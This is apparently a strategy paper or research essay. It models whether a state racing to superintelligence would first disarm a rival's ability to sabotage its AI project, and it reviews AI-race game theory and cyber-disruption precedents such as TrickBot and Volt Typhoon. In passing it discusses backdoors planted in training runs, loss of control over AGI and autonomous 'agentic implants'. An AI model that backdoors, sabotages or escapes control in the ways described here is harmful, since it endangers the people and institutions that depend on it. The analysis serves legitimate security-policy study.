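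The model sets the value of holding back at zero, but Wohlstetter's point about comparative risks applies here too, because Arden may fear that Corvia will reach superintelligence first if Arden waits. If Arden values holding back at −20, the longest dash it would try without attacking rises from 5.8 to 7.8 months, and the longest it would try after a disarming attack rises to 11.8 months.

Hardening would help Arden without an attack. If it made sabotage take three times as long to succeed, raising τ from 3 months to 9, Arden could dash for up to about 13.3 months, compared with 9.8 after a perfect disarming attack. Doubling τ would allow 9.5 months, nearly as long as disarming does, with much less risk of war. Disarming as well as tripling τ would raise the limit to 17.3 months. In the earlier example with twenty sabotage attempts, hardening and disarming reinforced each other, but here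 their effects only add, because this model treats sabotage as a steady danger, with no fixed number of attempts for Arden to use up.

Delaney notes, however, that protecting American AI projects would take so much time, effort and money that China might catch up in the meantime. A disarming attack is attractive because it would be quick.

### What the model omits

An attack would reveal the dash, so any surviving saboteurs could start work at once instead of two months in. Suppose Corvia's success rate falls in proportion to the capacity it loses. Leaving aside the risk of war, Arden would have to disable at least 37 per cent of that capacity for a six-month dash to be worth trying, 71 per cent for an eight-month dash and 87 per cent for a nine-month dash. Corvia would also rebuild with a bigger budget and its leaders' attention, so it may recover faster than Arden had ever seen it do before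 the attack.

Arden also has to estimate Corvia's regeneration time, which Corvia has every reason to hide. If Arden believes Corvia needs six months to rebuild when it needs only three, Arden will attack before an eight-month dash expecting a 51 per cent chance of success, but its real chance will be 19 per cent. It will have risked a war for a dash it would not have tried if it had known the true regeneration time.

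Disarming the rival first can also be worthwhile for a leader that doesn't know its breakout time, even if none of the possible times falls inside the window. Suppose Arden thinks its dash is equally likely to take five months or eleven. If it knew the dash would take five, nothing would deter it. If it knew the dash would take eleven, even a perfect disarming attack wouldn't make the dash worthwhile. Under uncertainty, dashing without an attack has an expected loss of about 11, so Arden holds back, while disarming its rival first gives an expected gain of about 43. Since nobody knows how long a dash to superintelligence would take, this may be the more realistic case.

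Corvia also makes no decisions in the model. If it thought an attack was coming, it might sabotage Arden early, before it lost the chance. Schelling described this fear of going second, and Kent and Thaler tried to measure it for nuclear forces. Corvia might also mistake a raid on its hackers for the start of a wider war, or Arden might mistake Corvia's warnings for a bluff. The model treats the chance of war as a known number, but that chance would depend on how each government interpreted the other's actions during a few days of crisis.

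Arden's leaders might not decide by expected value alone, either. Abecassis suggests in the MIRI essay that a cautious government might hold back if it was likely to lose a massive investment, even when the expected value favoured racing. He adds that uncertainty could instead push leaders to assume the worst about the other side and act early. Treating a country as one decision-maker is also only partly accurate. Delaney thinks it fits China fairly well but the United States less well, because many private companies there make the important decisions about AI.

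### How published models treat an attack on the rival

Researchers have modelled the AI race in several ways, but most of these models don't let one state attack the other.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, set up a game between two equal countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into managing risk. One of the two is certain to reach AGI first. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x of getting there first, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both bear a shared cost c, which covers dangers such as uncontrolled AI or war between great powers. Acceleration is the better choice, whatever the other country does, if

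(0.5 − x) × (payoff for being first − payoff for being second) > c

When this holds, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would do better if neither did. Otherwise, they face a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

For example, if being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20 and x is 0.3, the left-hand side is 16, so a shared cost of 20 would make it a coordination game. Neither country can interfere with the other's project in this game, so there are no saboteurs to disarm. But sabotage could be included through x, since a cautious country that could sabotage its rival would have a better chance of still getting there first. If both countries learned to disable each other's saboteurs and x fell to 0.2, the left-hand side would rise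 to 24, and a shared cost of 20 would no longer make restraint stable. The RAND report doesn't extend the game this way, though it lists unequal countries and sequential moves among the changes that could alter its results.

Root does let the states attack each other, and his simplest game ends in mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might make possible, followed by repeated play and pre-emptive strikes. Each addition sharpens the competition and makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes cumulative dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Root's model comes nearest to the disarming attack, but the findings he highlights are about the general pull towards conflict. They don't depend on how long a state needs to recover from an attack, which is the deciding factor in the model above.

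Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, has two players who choose when to deploy AGI. The state that deploys pays a cost I and has a probability π of keeping the system under control. If it does, it wins a prize worth V, apart from a share S that goes to the other player, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If it doesn't, both players suffer a catastrophe costing D. Since the catastrophe hits the player who waited just as hard, it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. A player prefers to go first once the prize reaches

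V* = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D doesn't appear in this formula at all. But for deployment to be worthwhile in itself, the prize would have to be worth at least (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". With invented values of 10 for I, 0.6 for π, 300 for D and zero for S, players would rush to deploy for any prize above about 17, although deployment is a losing bet unless the prize exceeds about 217. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the second figure would rise to about 417 and the first wouldn't change.

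Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where the threshold for striking first is

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the first strike destroys the rival's weapons before it can retaliate, and D is the loss if the strike fails. This formula fits a disarming attack on saboteurs much better than the one for the AGI race, because the attacker can fail and suffer a loss. If the attack itself uses up nothing of value, the prize is 100 and failure means losing 300, a state should strike only if its chance of success is at least 75 per cent. The chance of failure can therefore be at most 25 per cent, the same as the limit on the chance of war for a six-month dash.

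The nuclear comparison matters because Tan claims there is no credible threat of a second strike in an AGI race. If the leader keeps control of its AGI, it will dominate its rival in every domain, and if it loses control, both sides are ruined. So the slower state gains nothing by waiting.

Applying this claim to sabotage raises two problems. First, the claim may be wrong about nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think a state that is behind in AI could probably harden its nuclear systems enough to keep a credible second strike. Fearon, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), also expects mutual nuclear vulnerability to survive AGI. Second, the claim concerns what happens after deployment. A dash takes months, and until it ends the slower state can still use its hackers, agents and missiles. Tan's model doesn't include sabotage,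 since its players can only deploy or wait.

Tan expects that a slower state may deploy an unsafe AI system of its own in self-defence if good monitoring shows that its rival is about to reach AGI. A disarming attack on Corvia would not prevent this, since it would remove Corvia's saboteurs but leave its AI labs running.

Tan also assumes that the chance of keeping AGI under control rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. An attack puts Arden under time pressure, because Corvia's forces will return. If six months of safety work gave Arden a 45 per cent chance of keeping control, Tan's formula would give it about 70 per cent after twelve. The dash model above counts a finished dash as a win, so it overstates what Arden gains from rushing to finish before those forces return.

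Other published models treat a dash as a breach of an agreement. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state's chance of winning after it defects depends heavily on how quickly others detect the violation. The chance might be close to 50 per cent with rapid detection and much higher with slow detection. Suppose winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, an uncontrolled race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the loser gets nothing. Defecting is then better than keeping the agreement if the first defector's chance of winning is above 62.5 per cent. Detection plays the same role here as R in the dash model, but the other side can respond only by joining the race.

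Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies how long two countries could keep up an agreed pause in AI development. If one country discovers that the other has secretly advanced, it restarts its own development. For the agreement to last, each side needs enough time to do this, at least 6.9 months in the worked example. But compute, the chips and data centres that AI research runs on, keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat could advance faster and faster. The time a country six months behind would need to catch up with the frozen frontier falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months two years later. It drops below 6.9 months after about nineteen months, and from then on the agreement no longer holds.

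Gan's figures describe a follower catching up, not a leader dashing ahead, but they suggest how quickly breakout times might shrink. If Arden's breakout time fell from 12 months to 5.7 over two years, it would begin above the window in the dash model, where deterrence holds even after a disarming attack. It would then pass through the window, where disarming defeats deterrence, and end at the point where Arden could dash without attacking anyone. Disarming would matter for perhaps a year. Barnett and Scher mention that countries could push breakout times back up by reducing their AI capabilities and infrastructure.

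Gan's scenario also shows how much depends on when the rival notices. At full speed, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 18 months. Research speeds up as the AI improves, so the first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half only 3. Eighteen months looks far too long for a dash to escape sabotage, but if Corvia recognised the danger only at the halfway point, it would have three months to stop Arden. In the dash model, Arden would take that risk without disarming Corvia first.

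| Model | What a state can do | Can it attack its rival's capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Develop AI at the baseline pace or accelerate | No |
| Root | Cooperate or sabotage, with pre-emptive strikes in a later version | Yes |
| Tan, AGI race | Deploy AGI or wait | No |
| Tan, nuclear comparison | Strike first or wait | Yes, its nuclear arsenal |
| *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | Keep an agreement or defect | No |
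| Gan | Keep a pause, monitor it, advance secretly or restart | No |

### How well sabotage works

How much a leader could gain by disarming its rival depends on how well sabotage works. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their case for MAIM partly on the "relative ease" of sabotaging an AI project. Abecassis disputes this in the MIRI essay. The evidence on either side is indirect because, as he points out, apart from export controls, states don't yet seem to be threatening or sabotaging each other's AI progress. It has to come from other kinds of sabotage and from war games.

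Stuxnet damaged 11 per cent of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Abecassis expects a similar attack on AI hardware to be harder, because the chips may have different designs and be held by different organisations. Operators who noticed the attack could limit the damage with a step as simple as turning off the power.

Gan's model assumes that research needs four times as much compute to go twice as fast, so losing 11 per cent of the chips would slow research by only about 6 per cent and lengthen a six-month dash by about eleven days. Arden might avoid even that delay by moving some compute to research from serving customers, which takes up nearly half of an AI company's compute in Gan's baseline. Corvia would have to destroy about three quarters of the research compute to halve the speed of the dash. Gan assumes this relationship and doesn't estimate it from data, but if it is even roughly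 right, partial damage to hardware is a poor way to slow a dash.

If a saboteur corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to a saved version of the model and lose only the work done since that save, plus the time it takes to find out what went wrong. Abecassis concedes that developers may not notice the corruption right away. He also doubts that missiles, drones or space-based weapons could hit enough of the hardware, and thinks such open attacks would raise doubts about the saboteur's willingness to carry them out.

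Delaney takes the opposing view that compute is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. The disagreement is partly about how many sites the saboteur has to hit. If the dash depends on a few huge sites and Arden can't move the work, Corvia needs to destroy only those sites. If Arden can shift the work to data centres elsewhere, Corvia has to find most of them. Delaney also points out that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could set AI development back by years, and that the United States probably couldn't intercept every missile. Such an attack would do far more than delay a dash, but few governments would order one to stop a training run.

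Abecassis draws on war games including *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Sabotage slows both sides' AI projects in these games, but in the ones he has seen, even unrestricted espionage, cyberwarfare and missile strikes have not halted a project.

If sabotage only causes delay, the dash model above overstates the danger to Arden. Suppose that each successful act of sabotage sets the project back by a month, and that Corvia manages one every three months. Arden then makes two months of progress every three months. If sabotage starts two months into a six-month dash, the dash takes eight months. Sabotage would halt the project only if each success set Arden back at least three months, the time Corvia needs for the next one.

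Disarming Corvia would therefore save Arden about two months. This is a small gain for an act that might start a war, unless Corvia could use the extra time to do something decisive, such as catch up. Delaney counts sabotage as a success if it delays American AI development by at least six months. In 2025, he and Wildeford estimated that China was about that far behind.

A six-month delay might not be enough to close a six-month gap. In Gan's scenario, the slower country gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. As it closes the gap, it has less left to copy, so it needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The same sabotage could therefore be nearly useless to a rival short of chips but decisive for one with plenty of them, so a leader would have much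 more reason to disarm the rival with plenty.

Disarming the rival gains the leader little if sabotage is weak, because deterrence is then weak too. If sabotage is strong, the leader gains more, but the few saboteurs it misses do more harm. In the model in which sabotage stops the dash, if sabotage succeeds after one month on average, Arden would have to disable at least 79 per cent of Corvia's capacity before a six-month dash was worth trying, compared with 37 per cent if it succeeds after three months. Sabotage may more often be weak as time passes, since *Against racing to AGI* suggests that advances in AI surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible, even without a disarming attack.

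A disarming attack could not undo sabotage that had already happened. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so. The Americans might then not trust their own models with the sensitive military work that a decisive strategic advantage depends on. Even if Arden wiped every server Corvia owns, it might still not know whether the model it trained last year has a backdoor.

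## Disabling a rival's cyber forces

Whether Arden could put Corvia's hackers out of action depends on what it would have to remove. A state needs roughly four things for cyber sabotage. The first is skilled people. The second is flaws in other people's software, above all zero-days, which the software's makers don't know about. The third is access, meaning footholds that its hackers already hold inside networks they may one day want to damage. The fourth is infrastructure, meaning the servers and hijacked devices that carry the hackers' commands and hide where they come from.

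Infrastructure is the most exposed, because much of it sits outside Corvia, often on equipment whose owners don't know hackers are using it. Arden can remove only the access it finds. It can close a flaw by fixing the software, but the fix protects only those who install it. The people are the hardest to reach. Arden's police can arrest Corvian agents in Arden, but most of the hackers work in Corvia, and they can rebuild everything else.

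Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone*, attribute the weak record of cyberattacks in war to human limits, such as how fast analysts can develop targets, operators can write code to exploit flaws, and teams can replace the tools they have used. They cite the strategist Martin Libicki's view that cyberwar "cannot disarm or destroy the enemy". But a state racing ahead would only need to disarm its rival temporarily.

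### Persistent engagement

The United States already disrupts foreign hackers in peacetime as a matter of policy. In 2018 Cyber Command, the branch of the American military that fights in computer networks, adopted a strategy called persistent engagement. Under this strategy it confronts adversaries continually instead of waiting for a serious attack, and shares what it learns with partners. The Pentagon also uses the phrase "defend forward", which means disrupting hostile activity close to its source, before it reaches American networks. General Paul Nakasone, who then led Cyber Command, described this as "acting outside our borders, being outside our networks".

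According to a Washington Post report carried by the Los Angeles Times (2019), two changes in 2018 made this easier. A presidential order gave Cyber Command more freedom to attack as long as it caused no deaths, significant damage or destruction, and Congress classed clandestine operations below that threshold as traditional military activity. Cyber Command also sent teams to help defend networks in Montenegro, Macedonia and Ukraine, and they came back with unfamiliar malware that private researchers traced to Russian military intelligence. Once defenders know what a hostile tool looks like, they can block it on every network they protect, so collecting samples takes little effort and leaves a rival with fewer usable tools.

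None of this amounts to a plan for a disarming attack. One defence official told the Post that part of the aim was to "inject a little friction, sow confusion". But a leading state with such a policy already has staff, legal authority and years of practice that it could use in a disarming attack, and its routine operations could hide the start of a gradual one.

### The Internet Research Agency, 2018

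The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media. During the US midterm elections of November 2018, and for about a day afterwards, US Cyber Command blocked the company's internet access. Officials said the aim was to stop it from casting doubt on the results while votes were being counted.

Since October, Cyber Command had also been sending emails, pop-ups and text messages to the agency's trolls and to hackers in Russian military intelligence, telling them that it knew their real names. Two people told the Post that this disturbed some of the agency's managers so much that they began an internal hunt for leakers. A state may therefore be able to make its rival's hackers suspect each other, even though it can't arrest them in their own country.

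Opinions differed on how much this achieved. Senator Mike Rounds credited Cyber Command with preventing serious intrusions, while Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies who had not been briefed on the details, thought such an operation would be a "pinprick". Buchanan (2019), in *What to Make of Cyber Command's Operation Against the Internet Research Agency*, pointed out that Russia might have chosen to do little that year and save its efforts for 2020. He also thought the agency was probably a much easier target than Russia's intelligence services, and the operation had to work for only two days. Cyber Command's 2016 campaign against the Islamic State had been less impressive. Ash Carter, then defence secretary, later said the command "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques".

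Buchanan saw the 2018 operation as an attempt to take away a capability temporarily, not to deter or bargain. That makes it a small version of the disarming attack, carried out to protect an election rather than a race ahead in AI.

The trolls seem to have returned. In October 2019 Facebook removed 50 Instagram accounts that it said came from Russia and showed some links to the agency. *The IRACopyPasta Campaign* (François, Nimmo and Eib, 2019) shows one of the accounts posting in March 2019, about four months after the operation. According to the paper, reusing the agency's old images, as these accounts did, isn't enough to prove who ran them. The operators took great care to avoid detection, mostly copying posts by real Americans, and so attracted few followers. In March 2020 Facebook removed another network that had likely ties to the agency and seemed to operate from Ghana and Nigeria,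 according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy.

However, four months is a poor measure of the agency's recovery. Its internet connection was probably back within days, and social media companies had been deleting its accounts for reasons unrelated to Cyber Command. Spreading propaganda, as the agency did, also takes much less skill and access than sabotage.

### TrickBot, 2020

TrickBot was a network of servers and infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware, among other things. American officials feared that it could disrupt the 2020 election. Intel 471, a security company, detected the first action against it on 22 September 2020, and officials later told the Washington Post that Cyber Command was responsible. In October Microsoft and its partners also used court orders to shut down TrickBot servers.

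Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that the company disabled 62 of the 69 core servers it had identified. The criminals tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft's coalition disabled all but one. Microsoft reported a 94 per cent success rate, or 120 of 128 servers. Counting the replacements makes the result look slightly better, because the eight surviving servers equal about 12 per cent of the original 69. But seven of the eight were hijacked household or office devices that the coalition was still cleaning up.

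The campaign's speed mattered as much as its coverage. Microsoft could find a new server, identify the company hosting it and have it shut down in under three hours, and one hosting company acted within six minutes. The criminals seemed to spend their time rebuilding instead of attacking, and they turned to a competing gang for help. Microsoft had always aimed to disrupt them during the election period, and by that measure the campaign appears to have gone well.

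The takedown didn't finish TrickBot off. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, counted over 140,000 victims in the eleven months after it, and TrickBot topped their list of the most common malware in May, June and September 2021. That ranking somewhat overstates the recovery, because Emotet, the only larger botnet in 2020, had itself been taken down in January 2021. Emotet came back after ten months, with TrickBot helping to spread it, and Check Point Research's *Malware Spotlight* put its activity after that at no less than half the level before its takedown. Each gang helped the other recover, which suggests that Arden should worry about Corvia's friends as well as Corvia.

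Intel 471 had predicted something like this. It thought that the operators would have little trouble rebuilding the network even if every computer in it were disinfected at once, and that lasting success would probably need law enforcement. Although police can sometimes arrest criminals, they can't arrest a rival government's hackers in that government's own capital.

### Volt Typhoon's routers, 2023 to 2026

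The closest precedent for disarming a saboteur involves Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water systems. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said China's hackers were preparing to harm Americans if a conflict broke out. Volt Typhoon disguised the origin of its attacks by sending its traffic through the KV botnet, a network of hijacked home and small-office routers.

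The FBI attacked the botnet in December 2023, and the Justice Department announced the operation on 31 January in *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* (2024). Agents deleted the malware from hundreds of American routers and blocked the routers' contact with the hackers. Restarting a router would undo this protection, and most of the routers were too old to receive security updates.

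The hackers noticed almost at once. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, watched their response and described it in *KV-botnet* (2024). Backup servers had started working on about 5 December, the day before a judge signed the first FBI warrant. On 8 December the hackers spent eight straight hours trying to retake devices, and the next day nearly ten. In four days they contacted about 3,000 devices, including a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. Lumen blocked traffic to the new servers, and by the end of January Black Lotus Labs judged the main part of the botnet to be dead. A second part called JDY, which scanned the internet for targets, shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650.

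Volt Typhoon itself kept operating. In August 2024 researchers caught it using a zero-day flaw in software that internet providers rely on. The next month, according to SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Rebuilding Botnet*, the security company SecurityScorecard saw the botnet return with the same core infrastructure and techniques. A Black Lotus Labs report that The Hacker News (2026) covered in June instead described the botnet's main part as still largely defunct and JDY as having grown to more than 1,500 devices. The two accounts may partly overlap, since SecurityScorecard called its revived cluster JDYFJ.

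JDY also came back more resilient. It had relied on two models of Cisco router, but by 2026 it used devices from at least seven manufacturers, most of them in the United States. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the American military and associated organisations.

The FBI's operation deleted malware from routers that helped disguise Volt Typhoon, but this did not remove the group from power companies' networks. To end its capacity for sabotage, the United States would also have had to find the group inside each utility it had entered, and no public evidence suggests that anyone has done this across a whole country.

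### How long rebuilding takes

| Target | Disruption | Earliest reported return | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency | November 2018 | About 4 months, with uncertain attribution | Smaller audience, better hidden |
| TrickBot | September to October 2020 | About 7 months to become the most common malware | Over 140,000 victims within 11 months |
| Emotet | January 2021 | About 10 months | At least half its earlier activity |
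| Volt Typhoon's botnet | December 2023 | About 9 months | Main part largely defunct, scanning part back to full size by June 2026 |

Hackers start rebuilding within days, and public evidence suggests they have a working capability again four to ten months later. The six months assumed in the earlier model of the dash is therefore a reasonable guess. If Corvia needs two months to detect and respond to a dash, this range would make the window for a disarming attack two to eight months long.

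These dates are rough because outsiders date a revival from when they notice it, and the real return may have come earlier. None of these operations tried to disable everything. The FBI aimed mainly at one part of one botnet, and Microsoft wanted to protect an election. A state preparing to race ahead would hit harder, but its rival, having just lost its hackers' tools in a crisis, would rebuild more urgently than a criminal gang.

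The record is also mostly about servers and hijacked devices, which are the easiest things to replace. Access inside a well-defended AI company could take much longer to regain. According to Lawfare, the KV botnet had been active for nearly two years before its disruption. If Corvia had spent that long getting into Arden's laboratories, six months might be far too short to get back in, especially with Arden's security staff now watching for another attempt.

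The war in Ukraine offers a different kind of evidence, because Russia's hackers used up their own tools. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026) cites an analysis by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He found that Russian cyberattacks became much less sophisticated within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as operators ran out of their initial resources and fell back on cruder methods. So even a major cyber power could not replace good tools as fast as it used them up in a war.

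The time a rival needs to rebuild also matters less if the leader keeps attacking. While Microsoft kept shutting down new servers, TrickBot's operators had little time for anything else. Arden could likewise keep attacking throughout the dash, so that Corvia would have to rebuild faster than Arden destroyed. Microsoft's campaign worked partly because hosting companies around the world cooperated. Corvia could move its servers onto its own territory, beyond the reach of foreign court orders, but Arden could more easily recognise and block traffic coming openly from Corvia.

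### Why access likely to be lost gets used sooner

So far Corvia has waited for Arden to act. But a state that expects to lose its access can use it before that happens. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) worked out when a state should use a means of exploiting a particular target, given that it may reveal the means by using it or lose the chance by waiting. They call this means a resource, and it can be an insider as well as software.

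Two probabilities describe a resource. Its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state uses it now. Its persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the state leaves it alone. Each year the state sees the current stakes, s, and it uses the resource only if they reach a threshold, T. G(T) is the average gain when it does. A gain next year is worth only a fraction w of the same gain today, typically about 0.9. The value of the resource, V, is then

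V = Pr(s ≥ T)(G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T))wPV

where Pr(s ≥ T) is the chance that this year's stakes are high enough. The first half of the formula covers years in which the state uses the resource, gains G(T) and may still have it afterwards. The second half covers years in which it waits. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

and the best threshold is the one that makes V largest.

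Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with the roll of a die. The stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, and using the resource halves its chance of surviving. If its persistence is 100 per cent, the state should wait for stakes of 4 or more, and the resource is worth 7.69. If its persistence is 10 per cent, the state should use it at any stakes, and it is worth 3.66. Raising stealth has the opposite effect to raising persistence, because a state has less reason to save a resource it can use repeatedly. With persistence fixed at 80 per cent, raising stealth from 10 to 80 per cent lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1.

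They think Stuxnet fits their model. The worm relied on four zero-day flaws, any of which somebody might have found and fixed, so its persistence was probably low. But it was well hidden and went undetected for 17 months. The model implies that a state should use such a weapon as soon as possible when the stakes are high, and the attackers apparently did.

Under the model, the Chinese government should not have restricted rare-earth exports in 2010. China supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of these minerals, which electronics manufacturers need, and it cut them off during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines elsewhere, and China couldn't use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev argue that it should have saved such a lasting advantage for something more important.

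### What a state that expects disarming should do

In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, a coming disarming attack reduces persistence. They don't analyse this case, but their formula applies to it. Suppose the stakes for Corvia are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 in any year. They suggest this pattern for international affairs, where the most important events matter far more than the rest. Suppose also that Corvia's access to Arden's AI companies has a 90 per cent chance of lasting another year if Corvia leaves it alone, and half that if Corvia uses it. Under the formula, Corvia should wait for stakes of at least 16, which come up one year in three.

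Now Corvia learns that Arden may be preparing to purge Arden's networks. If Corvia sees a 44 per cent chance of losing its access that way over the year, persistence falls from 90 to 50 per cent, and the best threshold falls from 16 to 4. If it thinks the purge is nearly certain, so that persistence is 10 per cent, it should use its access however low the stakes.

| Persistence | Stakes at which Corvia should act | Value of its access |
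|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 or more | 24.6 |
| 50% | 4 or more | 14.3 |
| 10% | Any | 11.0 |

Using the access today lowers Corvia's chance of still having it next year, so Corvia should act whenever the current stakes exceed w(P − S)V. If the access is about to disappear anyway, Corvia loses almost nothing by using it.

This is Schelling's fear of going second, except that Corvia only needs to fear losing a few passwords, not a war. That fear gives Arden a strong reason for secrecy. It also gives Arden a reason to worry about persistent engagement, the policy of constantly disrupting a rival's hackers, because it makes everything they hold less likely to last.

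However, Corvia may not gain much from acting early. If it ruins a training run a year before Arden planned to dash, Arden loses some work and learns how Corvia got in, and Corvia has used up its access while there was relatively little to stop. If Arden could repair the damage, it might even prefer this to having the same saboteurs still in place halfway through the dash. Early sabotage hurts Arden most if it destroys things that take years to replace, such as specialised chip-making equipment.

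Axelrod and Iliev also left out the target's strategy. Their target may find and fix flaws, but it does not plan around the attacking state's decisions, and they mention a two-sided version as future work. But Arden might pretend that a purge was coming to provoke Corvia into wasting its access, or keep quiet about intrusions it had found so that Corvia would feel safe.

They warn that a country shouldn't judge its vulnerability by the attacks it sees when the stakes are low, because a rival may be saving its best resources for something bigger. This is a problem for any leader that wants to disarm its rival. The intrusions Arden knows about are mostly those Corvia has already used. If Corvia has been patient, Arden is least likely to know about the ones Corvia has saved for a dash.

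### Does a lead in AI change the balance?

The contests described above were between human hackers, but that is changing quickly. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The *Just Security* article also reports that leading models solved almost none of the expert-level hacking challenges set by Irregular, an AI security company, until the middle of 2025, and 60 per cent of them by late autumn. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach the "High" cyber level in its safety framework. OpenAI had concluded that the model could develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. This evidence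 comes from tests and one disclosed campaign, and no one has yet seen two states with such systems fight each other in earnest.

The argument that AI favours the leader starts with zero-days, secret software flaws that are valuable because other people rarely find them. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that, over three years, researchers independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 per cent of the hundreds of flaws found in two popular web browsers. If Arden can set thousands of AI agents to search the same code, it might find many of the flaws Corvia has been saving and fix them within weeks. Axelrod and Iliev reached a similar conclusion about the growing market in zero-days. More searching makes each flaw less likely to stay usable, which encourages its owner to use it sooner.

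A leader could also use AI to attack on a larger scale. Microsoft's team had studied TrickBot for years and needed people in many countries to shut down its servers. AI agents might watch and disrupt hundreds of such networks at once. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House promises to adopt AI agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing how fast an attacker can do damage with how fast the victim can recover, and they argue that AI could speed up attacks so much that temporary damage becomes effectively permanent. They are discussing power grids and economies, but the comparison also applies to Corvia's hackers, who would never fully recover if Arden could find new servers faster than Corvia could set them up.

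Finding a flaw is quicker than getting everyone to fix it. One study that Axelrod and Iliev cite found about 30 per cent of published flaws still unpatched after a month, and many of the routers in the KV botnet could never receive a fix. AI can also produce more flaw reports than defenders can handle. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used piece of open-source software, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after low-quality AI-generated reports overwhelmed them. Arden can reduce these problems by protecting only what its dash depends on, since it can tolerate unpatched systems in hospitals and town councils for a few months if its AI laboratories are secure.

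The disarming attack is itself a cyber operation, with the usual weaknesses. Bahrami and colleagues quote a 2017 warning from a Pentagon advisory panel that stored cyber weapons can't be relied on to work when needed. They argue that cyber operations have made a difference in battle only when the attacker was much stronger than its victim, as when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008. Arden would have to disable many parts of Corvia's cyber forces at roughly the same time, without practising on the real targets. A large lead in AI might make it strong enough to do this, but a small one probably wouldn't.

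The slower state may not be behind for long, if Wildeford and Delaney's estimate of a six-month gap is right. A rival may also get some of the best tools without any lag, since the group in Anthropic's case used an American company's product. And Bahrami and colleagues think controls on supply are no longer enough to keep such capabilities from a rival, because of the spread of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

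AI could also shorten regeneration time. Russia's campaign in Ukraine faltered partly because it lacked skilled operators, and *Just Security* predicts that autonomous agents will ease that shortage considerably, because a single system might do the work of a whole organisation. Corvia could then set up new servers and find new software flaws much faster than TrickBot's operators did. AI would help less with work that depends on trust or patience, such as recruiting an insider at an AI company, which may take years however good the software is.

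Some AI tools would survive a takedown. *Just Security* describes "agentic implants", small AI systems installed on a compromised machine that make decisions without outside instructions. Google's threat researchers have seen early versions. Most of the operations described above worked by cutting hackers off from their machines, but an implant that needs no instructions could keep working. Arden would have to find and remove each one.

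The article concludes that nobody yet knows how such systems will shift the balance between attack and defence. For a disarming attack, though, Arden's advantage matters only during the dash, when automated research may be widening it. A lead in AI therefore probably helps Arden most against servers and stockpiled flaws, for a period of months, and least against insiders and implants already in place.

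That period may also put Arden under pressure. Its access to Corvia's networks, like Corvia's access to Arden's, may not last. Once Corvia has models as good as those Arden uses today, it may find and close many of the routes through which Arden planned to attack. Axelrod and Iliev's result then applies to Arden too, so Arden has a reason to strike before Corvia catches up, even if the stakes are not yet very high.

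Speed also makes such an attack more dangerous. States have hacked each other for decades with little serious escalation, and *Just Security* attributes this partly to human operators who calibrated each operation and could call it off. An operation run by AI agents might spread further than its operators intended, or its victim might mistake it for an attack on the systems that control its nuclear weapons. Corvia's military hackers, who would be near the top of Arden's target list, probably share networks with other parts of Corvia's armed forces.

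## Disabling missiles, agents and other physical means

Even if Arden shut all of Corvia's hackers out of its networks, it could still lose its project to a severed cable or a missile. Delaney lists physical options for a slower state, from hired criminals to nuclear weapons, and some would be much easier to remove than others. Arden could arrest a saboteur with little risk, but it would have to find him first. It probably knows where Corvia's missile bases are, but attacking one could start a war.

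### Agents, insiders and severed cables

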